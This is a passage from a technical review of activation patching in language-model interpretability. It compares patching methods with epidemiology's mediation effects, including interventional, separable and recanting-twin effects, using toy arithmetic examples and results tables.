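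Because researchers rarely know which components to pin, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices of M and W. Trying every combination is impossible, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which heads to include. It patches randomly drawn sets of heads, makes heads from the most damaging sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually reduces the size of the sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sets shrink from 142 heads to 7.

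They compared the resulting rankings with those from ordinary noising on five tasks in each of three models, using three scores. The first measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are patched, and the second measures how much remains when all the other heads are patched. The third is the first minus the damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits.

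| Method | Behaviour removed | Behaviour kept | Removed, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Without tuning for each task, the advantage over ordinary noising is tiny, and pinning can't explain it because the standard settings for all three models pin nothing. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the third score but lowered the other two. Training on sets of heads instead of single heads helped more consistently than pinning did.

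JuntaLearner saves time on large models. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching every head. These comparisons cover only attention heads.

### Is interaction an error or a finding?

*Slaying the Hydra* treats interaction mainly as a distortion. If a researcher wants to know which heads produced "Mary" in a given run, a low score for the Name Movers is misleading, because the backup heads that caused the low score had not taken over in that run. A method that selects heads by their individual scores could leave out the heads that produced the answer.

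In their earlier paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a fully modular account of a component must control for interaction, but they recommend reporting the interaction as a result. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who made the same case for mediated interaction in medicine. Subtracting the interaction from the noising effect leaves the pure effect, which excludes eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Removing the interaction completely for sets of components would also require testing every combination, which is impossible in a large model.

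Pinning suits a researcher who wants to explain one run. The ordinary noising effect is more useful for a developer who plans to disable a head, because the compensation is part of the outcome. The interaction is worth keeping when the goal is to distinguish writing an answer from working it out, because in this experiment it contains nearly all the evidence for the heads that detect the repetition.

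The sign of the interaction alone can't identify what a head does. It is positive both for Induction heads, which help the model's performance, and for Negative Name Movers, which hurt it. Testing whether one head's effect survives a change in another can separate some of these cases. The patterns were also easy to interpret here because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups by disabling them in combination. In a model whose heads have less distinct roles, the same numbers could reflect a mix of several relationships.

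## What patching data leave undecided about the mechanism

A researcher can know the exact effect of every head in a network without knowing which mechanism produces those effects. A patching experiment can distinguish two candidate mechanisms only if they predict different outputs for at least one internal state the experiment produces. If their predictions match for all of those states, the experiment doesn't *identify* the mechanism, and neither will repeating it on more prompts of the same kind.

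### Mechanisms that agree on every single patch

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* shows how to construct two mechanisms that patching one site at a time can't distinguish. Suppose site A feeds into site B, each holds a single number, and B normally copies A. On the recipient prompt, both numbers are 0. In the first mechanism, the output is A + B. In the second, it is A + B + A·(B − A).

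If a researcher patches only A, B copies the new value, so B − A is 0. If the researcher patches only B, A is still 0. The extra term is 0 in both cases, whatever values the researcher inserts.

| Run | A | B | A + B | A + B + A·(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A patched to 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B patched to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A patched to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
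| A patched to 2, B held at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The mechanisms differ only in the last two rows. This difference matters when researchers measure heads one at a time and use the results to predict the effect of changing two together.

The study calculated how many such terms can go undetected in cubic polynomials, whose terms are products of site values, such as A²B or B³. With two sites, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching one site gives a cubic curve, which fixes four numbers. The two curves share the unpatched run, so together they fix seven numbers and leave three of the ten dimensions (30.0 per cent) undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and the data fix 16 numbers, which leaves 71.4 per cent of the dimensions undetermined.

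These percentages apply to idealised connections, in which B is a straight-line function of A. A hidden term has to be zero at every value that B takes when it responds to A, which is harder if the connection is curved. For the normalisation steps that transformers use, the simplest hidden polynomial has degree 5. For softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, there is no hidden polynomial.

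In trained models, the evidence is faint because B's values scatter around any simple curve. The study examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, using a pair of attention layers as the sites in each. In every run, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all cubic mechanisms. But in 171 runs, the hidden term that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both sites were patched together. Randomly chosen terms sometimes had ratios near ten, but in 180 runs the predicted term's ratio was higher than 95 per cent of theirs. These figures measure how visible such an interaction would be if a model had one, and don't establish that any model does.

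### Testing whether a head's effect carries over

Researchers can test directly whether B's effect stays the same when A changes. Let Y(u, v) be the output with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for a site's own unpatched state. The *four-point transport contrast* is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if changing A to u doesn't alter the effect of changing B to v. In the example, T is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 for A + B and 7 − (−2) − 3 + 0 = 6 for the rival mechanism. Ordinary single-site patching omits two of the four runs, the one that patches both sites and the one that patches A while holding B at its unpatched value.

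The study ran this test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head changed the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This figure is a root-mean-square average over 256 combinations of states. The largest deviation for a single combination in each run had a median of 17.4 per cent across runs. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

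The result is reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse single-head measurements, but it covers only part of what the heads do. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by steering the Name Movers, and the test blocks this route by fixing the Name Mover's output at a chosen value. The test shows that the later layers combine the two outputs almost additively, which is compatible with the large interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between S-Inhibition heads and the rest of the network.

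Single-site data could not have replaced the extra runs. The study fitted a cubic model to the single-site data, and the model predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

### States that no prompt produces

Patching several sites at once produces more states, but some may never occur in normal use. Epidemiologists call the corresponding problem a failure of positivity, the condition that the relevant mediator values occur in both exposure groups.

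Suppose doctors give antibiotics to every AZT patient as a precaution, but only to some patients who don't take AZT. Estimating the natural indirect effect then requires outcomes for some AZT patients without antibiotics, and the data contain none. Researchers could fill the gap only by extrapolating from a statistical model.

A researcher can write any vector into a site, and the later layers will always compute an output from it. But that output may come from computations that the network never performs on ordinary text. This is a minor worry in the arithmetic example, because the patched sum of 7 and the recipient's 4 also occur together in the ordinary prompt (1 + 6) · 4. Real states hold much more than two numbers, so it is harder to check whether a patched state matches one that ordinary text would produce.

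Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use *support* to mean the set of states that natural inputs produce. They prove that patching only some coordinates of a state can produce a state outside the support, unless the support is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The disc includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. In experiments with three common intervention methods, they also found that altered states diverged from natural ones.

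Copying a whole state from a real run avoids the problem at the site, but the combination of that state with the recipient's bypass may still be new.

An unnatural state does no harm if the later layers ignore what is unnatural about it, but it can mislead when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs never activate the third unit. To turn a class-B input into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average states. This works for both B inputs in the example, but for one of them only because the third unit becomes active. In that case, the expected answer comes from a mechanism that the network never uses for real members of class A.

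A patch's effects can also depend on context. When Grant and colleagues extended the example, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Checking every context is impossible in a real model.

### A direction that transfers the answer by accident

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied how hidden pathways can mislead researchers who patch a single direction in a site's activations. Like Merin's clamp, such a patch replaces the value along that direction with the donor's and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Researchers often find the direction with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which optimises for one whose patches produce the predicted outputs.

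Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input x. It has three hidden units, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2·h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ is *dormant* because it could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, and a researcher patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. To match the donor along this direction, the patch has to raise the total h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each unit.

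| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂, each with its donor value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch transfers the donor's answer perfectly, although patching either unit alone or both together does not. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant unit uses that difference to change the output. In normal use, h₂ is never 2.

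Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, they used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. A successful patch should make the model give the wrong name. In the table, 0 per cent means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

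| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Prompts on which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the Name Movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

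In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, patching the full activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction weakened it considerably. Most of that weakening depended on variation that the MLP's output weights ignore, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction doesn't have to reflect anything the MLP has learned.

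Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. These directions could also explain why Hase and colleagues found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit a fact. An edit to one layer's weights can work by activating a dormant direction, whether or not that layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which no earlier component at the same position can bypass, and then checking the direction by other means.

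### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. Natural states usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

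They support this with the toy network, where the direction h₃ carries the signal and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore, they calculate an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled after part of the direction is removed. The removal shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened one. If it is first rescaled to unit length, as in the test that Makelov and colleagues use, the output is 5 again. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network. The MLP in GPT-2 has many output directions, so the same argument doesn't invalidate the results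 there.

Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2. They think a patch that changes the answer on 4.2 per cent of prompts has failed to find anything, and they report about 85 per cent in a study of another model. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the preferred answer goes from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues, however, argue that several components often share one signal, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

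The most widely applicable objection concerns a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the donor's answer. Nothing in training on a single pair favours a better solution than answer transfer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

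The indirect-object experiment had already met this standard, since it tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

The two groups mainly disagree about what counts as an explanation. One could say that the MLP contains two signals that always cancel and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues admit that in the toy network a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one, so their case relies on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units. The experiment with random weights supports them, because it is hard to credit an MLP with a signal that would be there even if it had learned nothing.

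### How often hidden pathways cause a success

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the wrong reason. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behaviour. Liu and Chen could then switch them off to see which patches had depended on them.

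Optimised patches often worked through pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. In one task, models had to choose between "he" and "she", and distributed alignment search (DAS) looked for a direction in activation space that would reverse the choice. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the successful patches worked mainly through these pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share varied from 0.2 per cent in GPT-2 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

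On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were, so measuring a patched state's distance from natural states didn't reveal the problem. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can produce a different answer through such a pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

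One test holds each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches depended on activity outside the natural range. For patches that copied a whole state, the figure was zero.

The test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. It also found some suspicious results in Qwen2.5-7B. After Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in that model, about 30 per cent of its remaining successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range activity. The evidence for whole-state patches is reassuring but limited, and a direction found by optimisation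 needs separate checks.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if an experiment puts the network only in natural states, the results may fit more than one explanation. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the point that mechanistic explanations are not unique. Several circuits can fit the same network. For example, if two components can each produce an answer alone, a circuit containing either one reproduces the behaviour. Several algorithms can also fit, and the choice between them may depend on how a researcher maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables.

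This translation is called an *alignment map*. According to Liu and Chen, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues note that this result depends on several assumptions, including that the map can be nonlinear.

An example with (a + b) · c shows how this can happen. Suppose a site holds only copies of a, b and c, and the later layers do all the arithmetic. The recipient's state is (2, 3, 4) and the donor's is (1, 6, 3). One researcher believes the site holds a + b, while another believes the network multiplies out the bracket and the site holds a · c. Each converts the recipient's state into new coordinates, replaces the first coordinate with the donor's value, and converts the result back.

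| | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment map | (a + b, b, c) | (a · c, b · c, c) |
| Recipient's state after translation | (5, 3, 4) | (8, 12, 4) |
| With the donor's value | (7, 3, 4) | (3, 12, 4) |
| Translated back | (4, 3, 4) | (0.75, 3, 4) |
| Output of the network | (4 + 3) · 4 = 28 | (0.75 + 3) · 4 = 15 |
| Output that the algorithm predicts | 7 · 4 = 28 | 3 + 12 = 15 |

Both predictions are exactly right, and would be for any other numbers as long as c is not 0. They are right even though the site holds neither the sum nor the product, because the alignment maps did the arithmetic.

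One reply is to restrict the maps. DAS usually allows only linear maps, which can't multiply two numbers that both vary, so this rules out the product. It doesn't rule out the sum, because addition is linear, but changing the recipient's operation does. If the recipient's problem is (b − a) · c, the translated state (4, 3, 4) gives (3 − 4) · 4 = −4, while a site that held the finished sum would still give 28. A linear map may also miss a value that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

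Another reply is to require that the map work on new examples. Wu and colleagues argue that success on unseen cases is evidence for a more interesting algorithm than one that returns the donor's answer. This test excludes a map that has memorised its training pairs, but it would not exclude the map for the product, which works for nearly all numbers. Generalisation and restrictions on the map therefore exclude different false explanations, so a convincing alignment needs both.

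*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence can support. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the information is readable there. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the intervention causes refusals under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against new ways of tricking the model. Running the intervention on one prompt shows what would have happened on that prompt with the activations changed, but applying the result to other prompts requires a further model of how the network works.

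Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the available evidence can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, changing from addition to subtraction reveals whether a site holds a sum or copies of the numbers.

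## Epidemiology's alternatives to natural effects, and their counterparts in a network

Epidemiologists generally can't identify the natural indirect effect when a treatment changes something that influences both the mediator and the outcome, as AZT does with pneumonia. They have therefore defined alternatives that they can identify from data. Patching researchers can run the natural comparison itself, so they don't need the alternatives for that reason. But each alternative corresponds to a different experiment on a network, and some of these experiments help distinguish a finished answer from a value the model still has to use.

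### Drawing the mediator at random

An *interventional effect* gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from a group, instead of the value that person would have had. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined the most widely used version in 2014, and Vansteelandt and Daniel extended the approach to several mediators in 2017. The interventional indirect effect is the population average of

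Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a, G(a'))

where G(a') is a random draw from the values of M(a') among people with the same characteristics before treatment, such as age and sex.

This effect suits policy questions. In the example of hormone replacement therapy, a health authority could assign screening at random with the same overall frequency, but it couldn't reproduce each woman's hypothetical screening. Because the effect depends only on the overall frequency, researchers don't need cross-world independence, and they can estimate the effect even if a variable like pneumonia is present. They still have to measure the common causes of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

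However, interventional indirect effects don't describe what happens within individuals. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that an indirect effect should at minimum meet the *sharp null criterion*, which requires it to be zero if the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Natural indirect effects meet this criterion, but interventional ones don't.

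*When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) gives a simple numerical case. Applied to Pearl's drug and aspirin, the case has two equally large groups of patients, and in both, aspirin works the same way with or without the drug.

| Group | Takes aspirin without the drug / with it | Recovers without aspirin / with it |
|---|---|---|
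| First half | no / yes | no / no |
| Second half | no / no | no / yes |

The drug makes the first half take aspirin, which doesn't help them. Aspirin would help the second half, but they never take it. The drug therefore cures nobody, and the natural indirect effect is 0. If doctors instead assign aspirin at random, as often as patients on the drug take it, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Half of the second group then recovers, which is a quarter of all patients. If doctors assign it as often as patients take it without the drug, nobody gets it and nobody recovers. The interventional indirect effect is the difference, 1/4.

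The effect would be 0 if doctors could recognise the two groups before treatment and draw within each group. In Miles's own counterexample, nothing measured before treatment reveals who belongs to which group, and the usual assumptions for estimating the interventional effect all hold. The effect can still come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4, even though the mediator transmits nothing for anyone.

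VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this objection in 2017. They argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that any overlap between these two groups is a further assumption. With that assumption, a non-zero interventional effect shows that mediation occurs in someone, but the effect's sign can be wrong.

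For example, suppose the drug stops 45 per cent of patients from taking aspirin that would do nothing for them. Another 45 per cent would benefit from aspirin, but the drug doesn't affect whether they take it. The remaining 10 per cent take aspirin only because of the drug, and recover because of the aspirin. The natural indirect effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. But aspirin use falls by 35 points overall and 55 per cent of patients would benefit from aspirin, so the interventional effect is −0.35 · 0.55, a loss of about 19 points.

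Yu and colleagues also respond to the objection that Miles's case is contrived. They prove that, for a randomised treatment and a yes-or-no mediator, the natural indirect effect minus the interventional one equals the covariance between the treatment's effect on a person's mediator and the mediator's effect on that person's outcome. Such correlations are likely to be common. For instance, the families best able to use a housing voucher to move to a better neighbourhood may also benefit most from living there.

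They illustrated this with data from Moving to Opportunity, a US trial of housing vouchers. The total effect on a mental health score was 0.084, while the interventional direct and indirect effects added up to 0.002. Natural effects always add up to the total effect, so at least one interventional effect must have differed from its natural counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues note that interventional effects were never designed to add up to the total. Yu and colleagues call their estimates purely illustrative because they lacked access to the restricted version of the data.

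Another reply is to look for conditions under which the two kinds of effect agree. Miles argued that they agree if the treatment and the mediator don't interact on average, even with a variable like pneumonia. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, found a flaw in his proof and a counterexample. The two groups of aspirin patients fit their conclusion, since the drug and aspirin don't interact in anyone and the two effects still differ.

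Miles concludes only that researchers should describe interventional effects as comparisons between two policies, not that they should abandon them. Applied researchers often don't describe them this way. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2023 review by Sarvet and colleagues covered 16 studies that estimated interventional effects, and all 16 contained statements that blurred the difference between interventional and natural effects.

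### Resampling a site from many donors

The counterpart in a network is to patch a site with states from many randomly chosen donors and average the results. Resampling a site is an established practice called resample ablation. Interpreting the difference between two such averages as an interventional indirect effect is an analogy with epidemiology.

Averaging can produce an indirect effect that no pair of prompts has. Suppose a site holds the sum in (a + b) · c and a researcher studies two pairs of prompts.

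| Pair | Contrasting prompt | Prompt to explain | Change in the sum | Effect of patching within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2 + 3) · 0 | (1 + 5) · 0 | 5 to 6 | None, because the multiplier is 0 |
| Second | (2 + 3) · 4 | (1 + 4) · 4 | None | None, because the sum is the same |

If the researcher draws donors at random from the two prompts being explained, half of the patches into the second pair insert a sum of 6 and give 24 instead of 20. The average effect over both pairs is 1. Patching within pairs gives the correct value of 0.

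Averaging can also hide whether a site holds the sum or the answer. Suppose the recipient is (2 + 3) · 4 and the donors are (1 + 6) · 3 and (1 + 6) · 5. If the site holds the sum, both patched runs give 7 · 4 = 28. If it holds the answer, they give 21 and 35, which also average 28. The individual outputs distinguish the two cases, so a researcher who resamples a site should record them before averaging.

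### Splitting the treatment

Robins and Richardson proposed a different approach in 2010, which is to split the treatment instead of intervening on the mediator. Suppose one ingredient of Pearl's drug treats the disease and another causes the headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. A trial could then give some patients a version without the second ingredient. If the first value in brackets refers to the ingredient that treats the disease and the second to the one that causes headaches, the *separable indirect effect* is the average of

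Y(a, a) − Y(a, a')

The separable effect here is how much recovery would change if the manufacturer removed the ingredient that causes headaches. Removing it doesn't require controlling how much aspirin patients take. The ingredient is a new variable of the kind that Naimi and colleagues described in their reply to Pearl. Stensrud and colleagues have used separable effects in studies where a competing event, such as death from another cause, can prevent the outcome.

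The method assumes that the headache ingredient affects recovery only through aspirin and that the other ingredient doesn't affect aspirin use. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser showed that if both assumptions hold for every patient, the separable effects equal the natural ones. A trial of the modified drug could test whether the assumptions hold on average, but not whether they hold for each patient.

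This gap leads to the main objection, from Chen and Lin, who prove that if the assumptions hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can be non-zero even if the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. A trial can test only this average version, so guaranteeing an indirect effect requires assumptions that go beyond what a trial can test. Chen and Lin still consider separable effects valuable in practice, as effects of the treatment's components.

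The split also fails if a component changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Chen and Lin discuss prenatal care, which may prevent premature births partly by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Prenatal care also discourages smoking, which affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. If advice on smoking belongs to the component that acts on pre-eclampsia, that component also affects premature birth by another route, and if it belongs to the rest of prenatal care, the rest also affects pre-eclampsia.

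Robins, Richardson and Shpitser therefore also allow a third component, here the advice on smoking. Chen and Lin reinterpret earlier estimates this way. Advice on smoking lowered the odds of premature birth by 0.7 per cent, preventing pre-eclampsia raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.06 per cent, and all other care lowered them by 54.3 per cent. But the first figure combines smoking's effect through pre-eclampsia with its effect by other routes. No component or pair of components gives the whole effect through pre-eclampsia and nothing else.

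### Editing separate parts of a prompt

In a prompt, the split can be made by changing different numbers. In (2 + 3) · 4, replacing 2 + 3 with 1 + 6 changes only the sum, and replacing 4 with 3 changes only the multiplier. The first edit raises the answer from 20 to 28, so the separable indirect effect is 8, which equals the pure indirect effect through a site that holds the sum.

These edits can show what a site holds when the researcher uses the edited prompts as donors and patches the site into the original prompt. The edits alone can't show this, because any model that does the arithmetic correctly will answer 28.

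| What the later layers use from the site | Donor (1 + 6) · 4 | Donor (2 + 3) · 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| The sum, or copies of a and b | 28 | 20 |
| The multiplier | 20 | 15 |
| The answer | 28 | 15 |
| All three inputs | 28 | 15 |

The second donor tests one of the assumptions behind the split, that the multiplier doesn't affect the mediator. If the site holds the sum, changing the multiplier leaves its content the same and the patch has no effect. If the site holds the answer, the patch transfers 15. Changing one feature of a prompt at a time is established practice in patching, as with the Louvre and Italian donors for the Colosseum prompt, but describing the results as separable effects is an analogy.

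Whether a split exists depends on the model's algorithm as well as on the prompt. If the model multiplies out the bracket and computes a · c + b · c, a site may hold a · c. The multiplier c then affects both this site and the product b · c, which bypasses it, just as smoking affects pre-eclampsia and also affects birth by other routes. Changing a alters only the site and changing b alters only b · c, but changing c alters both. Words can be harder to split than numbers. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender association, but it also removes an occupation.

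### Giving the recanting witness a twin

The natural effect along one path through pneumonia requires two values of pneumonia at once. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, avoids this by giving pneumonia an independent second copy, now called its *recanting twin*. If L(a) is a patient's own pneumonia value with AZT, the twin T(a) is drawn at random from the values of similar patients with AZT.

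Le and colleagues define the effect along the path from AZT through pneumonia and then antibiotics to survival as the average of

Y(a', T(a'), M(a, L(a))) − Y(a', T(a'), M(a, L(a')))

The patient's own pneumonia determines whether they get antibiotics, while the twin supplies the pneumonia that threatens their survival. For the path through pneumonia but not antibiotics, the roles are reversed:

Y(a', L(a), M(a, T(a))) − Y(a', L(a'), M(a, T(a)))

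The other two paths, one direct and one through antibiotics only, keep their natural definitions. A fifth term makes the effects add up to the total effect. This term is zero if pneumonia doesn't confound the relationship between antibiotics and survival.

These effects are meant to show whether a path transmits anything. Díaz describes them as changing the information that travels along an arrow without changing the variable it comes from. Díaz compares this to discrimination experiments in which researchers change the name on a job application but not the applicant's race. The method requires a correct causal graph and assumptions that rule out hidden confounding, but each effect is zero whenever its path is inactive in everyone. Interventional effects lack this kind of guarantee.

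But the size and even the sign of the effect can be wrong, as the two AZT populations from the identification example show. In both, one-third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two-thirds with it, and only untreated pneumonia is fatal. The effects on survival along the path through pneumonia and antibiotics are these:

| Effect | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −1/3 | 0 |
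| Recanting-twin | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The twin has pneumonia in one-third of cases. Patients lack antibiotics in one-third of cases if their prescription follows the pneumonia status they would have with AZT, and in two-thirds if it follows the status they would have without AZT. Because the draws are independent, deaths fall from 2/9 to 1/9 in both populations. The recanting-twin effect ignores how each patient's two pneumonia values are paired, which is why it is identifiable and also why it can mislead. The fifth term does not reveal the problem here, because it is 0 in both populations.

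Díaz showed that a recanting-twin effect has the right sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction. In population 1, AZT causes pneumonia in some patients and prevents it in others, so this condition fails. Le and colleagues simulated many cases in which effects could differ in direction between individuals, and compared recanting-twin effects with the natural ones. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, they found the following disagreements:

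- The ranking of the four paths differed in 37.5 to 59.7 per cent of settings.
- The sign differed in 8.1 to 27.5 per cent of settings for the path through the twinned variable only.
- The sign differed in 18.4 to 36.7 per cent of settings for the path through that variable and then the mediator.

Disagreements became more common as the correlation between a person's two values of the twinned variable became more negative, and researchers can't observe that correlation in any study. The size of the fifth term didn't predict the disagreements. Some of the sign disagreements involved small effects; in one scenario, the differences were typically below 0.05. Le and colleagues chose the settings without a medical application in mind, so the percentages don't estimate how often real studies would go wrong.

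They prove that the two kinds of effect are equal in a linear outcome model if the mediator and the twinned variable don't interact. For yes-or-no outcomes, they derive limits on how much the two can differ, and researchers can calculate these limits from data.

A network version would modify path patching. In the example "(2 + 3) · (2 + 3 + 4)", path patching kept the direct route at 5, so the first sum's effect through the second bracket was 5 · 11 − 5 · 9 = 10. With a twin, the direct route would instead carry the first sum of an unrelated prompt. If that sum were 8, the effect would be 8 · 11 − 8 · 9 = 16.

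Path patching is established practice, but adding a twin is only an analogy. There is little reason to add one when the natural effect of 10 can be computed exactly. A twin could also create unnatural states. In the stories about Bob and Carla, for example, a pointer from one prompt may not match an address from another, so an active path could seem to transmit nothing.

### Which effects can tell an answer from an intermediate value?

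In the arithmetic example, the prompt to explain is (1 + 6) · 3 and the contrasting prompt is (2 + 3) · 4. For the interventional effect, the donors are (1 + 6) · 3 and (1 + 6) · 5. For the recanting-twin effect, the twinned variable is the multiplier, and the path bypasses the site.

| Effect | Site holds the sum | Site holds the answer | Status of the network experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, site clamped to its state on the contrasting prompt | −5 | 0 | Established |
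| Pure indirect effect | 8 | 1 | Established, as denoising |
| Interventional indirect effect | 8 | 8 | Resampling is established, the interpretation is an analogy |
| Separable indirect effect, from edited prompts alone | 8 | 8 | Prompt edits are established, the interpretation is an analogy |
| Recanting-twin effect of the multiplier around the site | −7 | 0 | Analogy |

Controlled and natural effects can distinguish the two sites, because only the site that holds the answer gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect equal to the total effect on every pair of prompts.

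The interventional effect fails in this example only because of the averaging, and the separable effect fails because it doesn't involve the site. Both designs work if the researcher looks at individual outputs and patches in activations from the edited prompts. The recanting-twin effect succeeds, but the total direct effect gives the same −7 and 0 without a random copy.

None of the five can distinguish the answer from a full set of inputs, or a sum from copies of a and b, because both members of each pair produce the same output. Telling them apart still requires changing what the later layers do, for example by using a different operation in the recipient prompt.

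## A patching study designed to separate the answer from the computation

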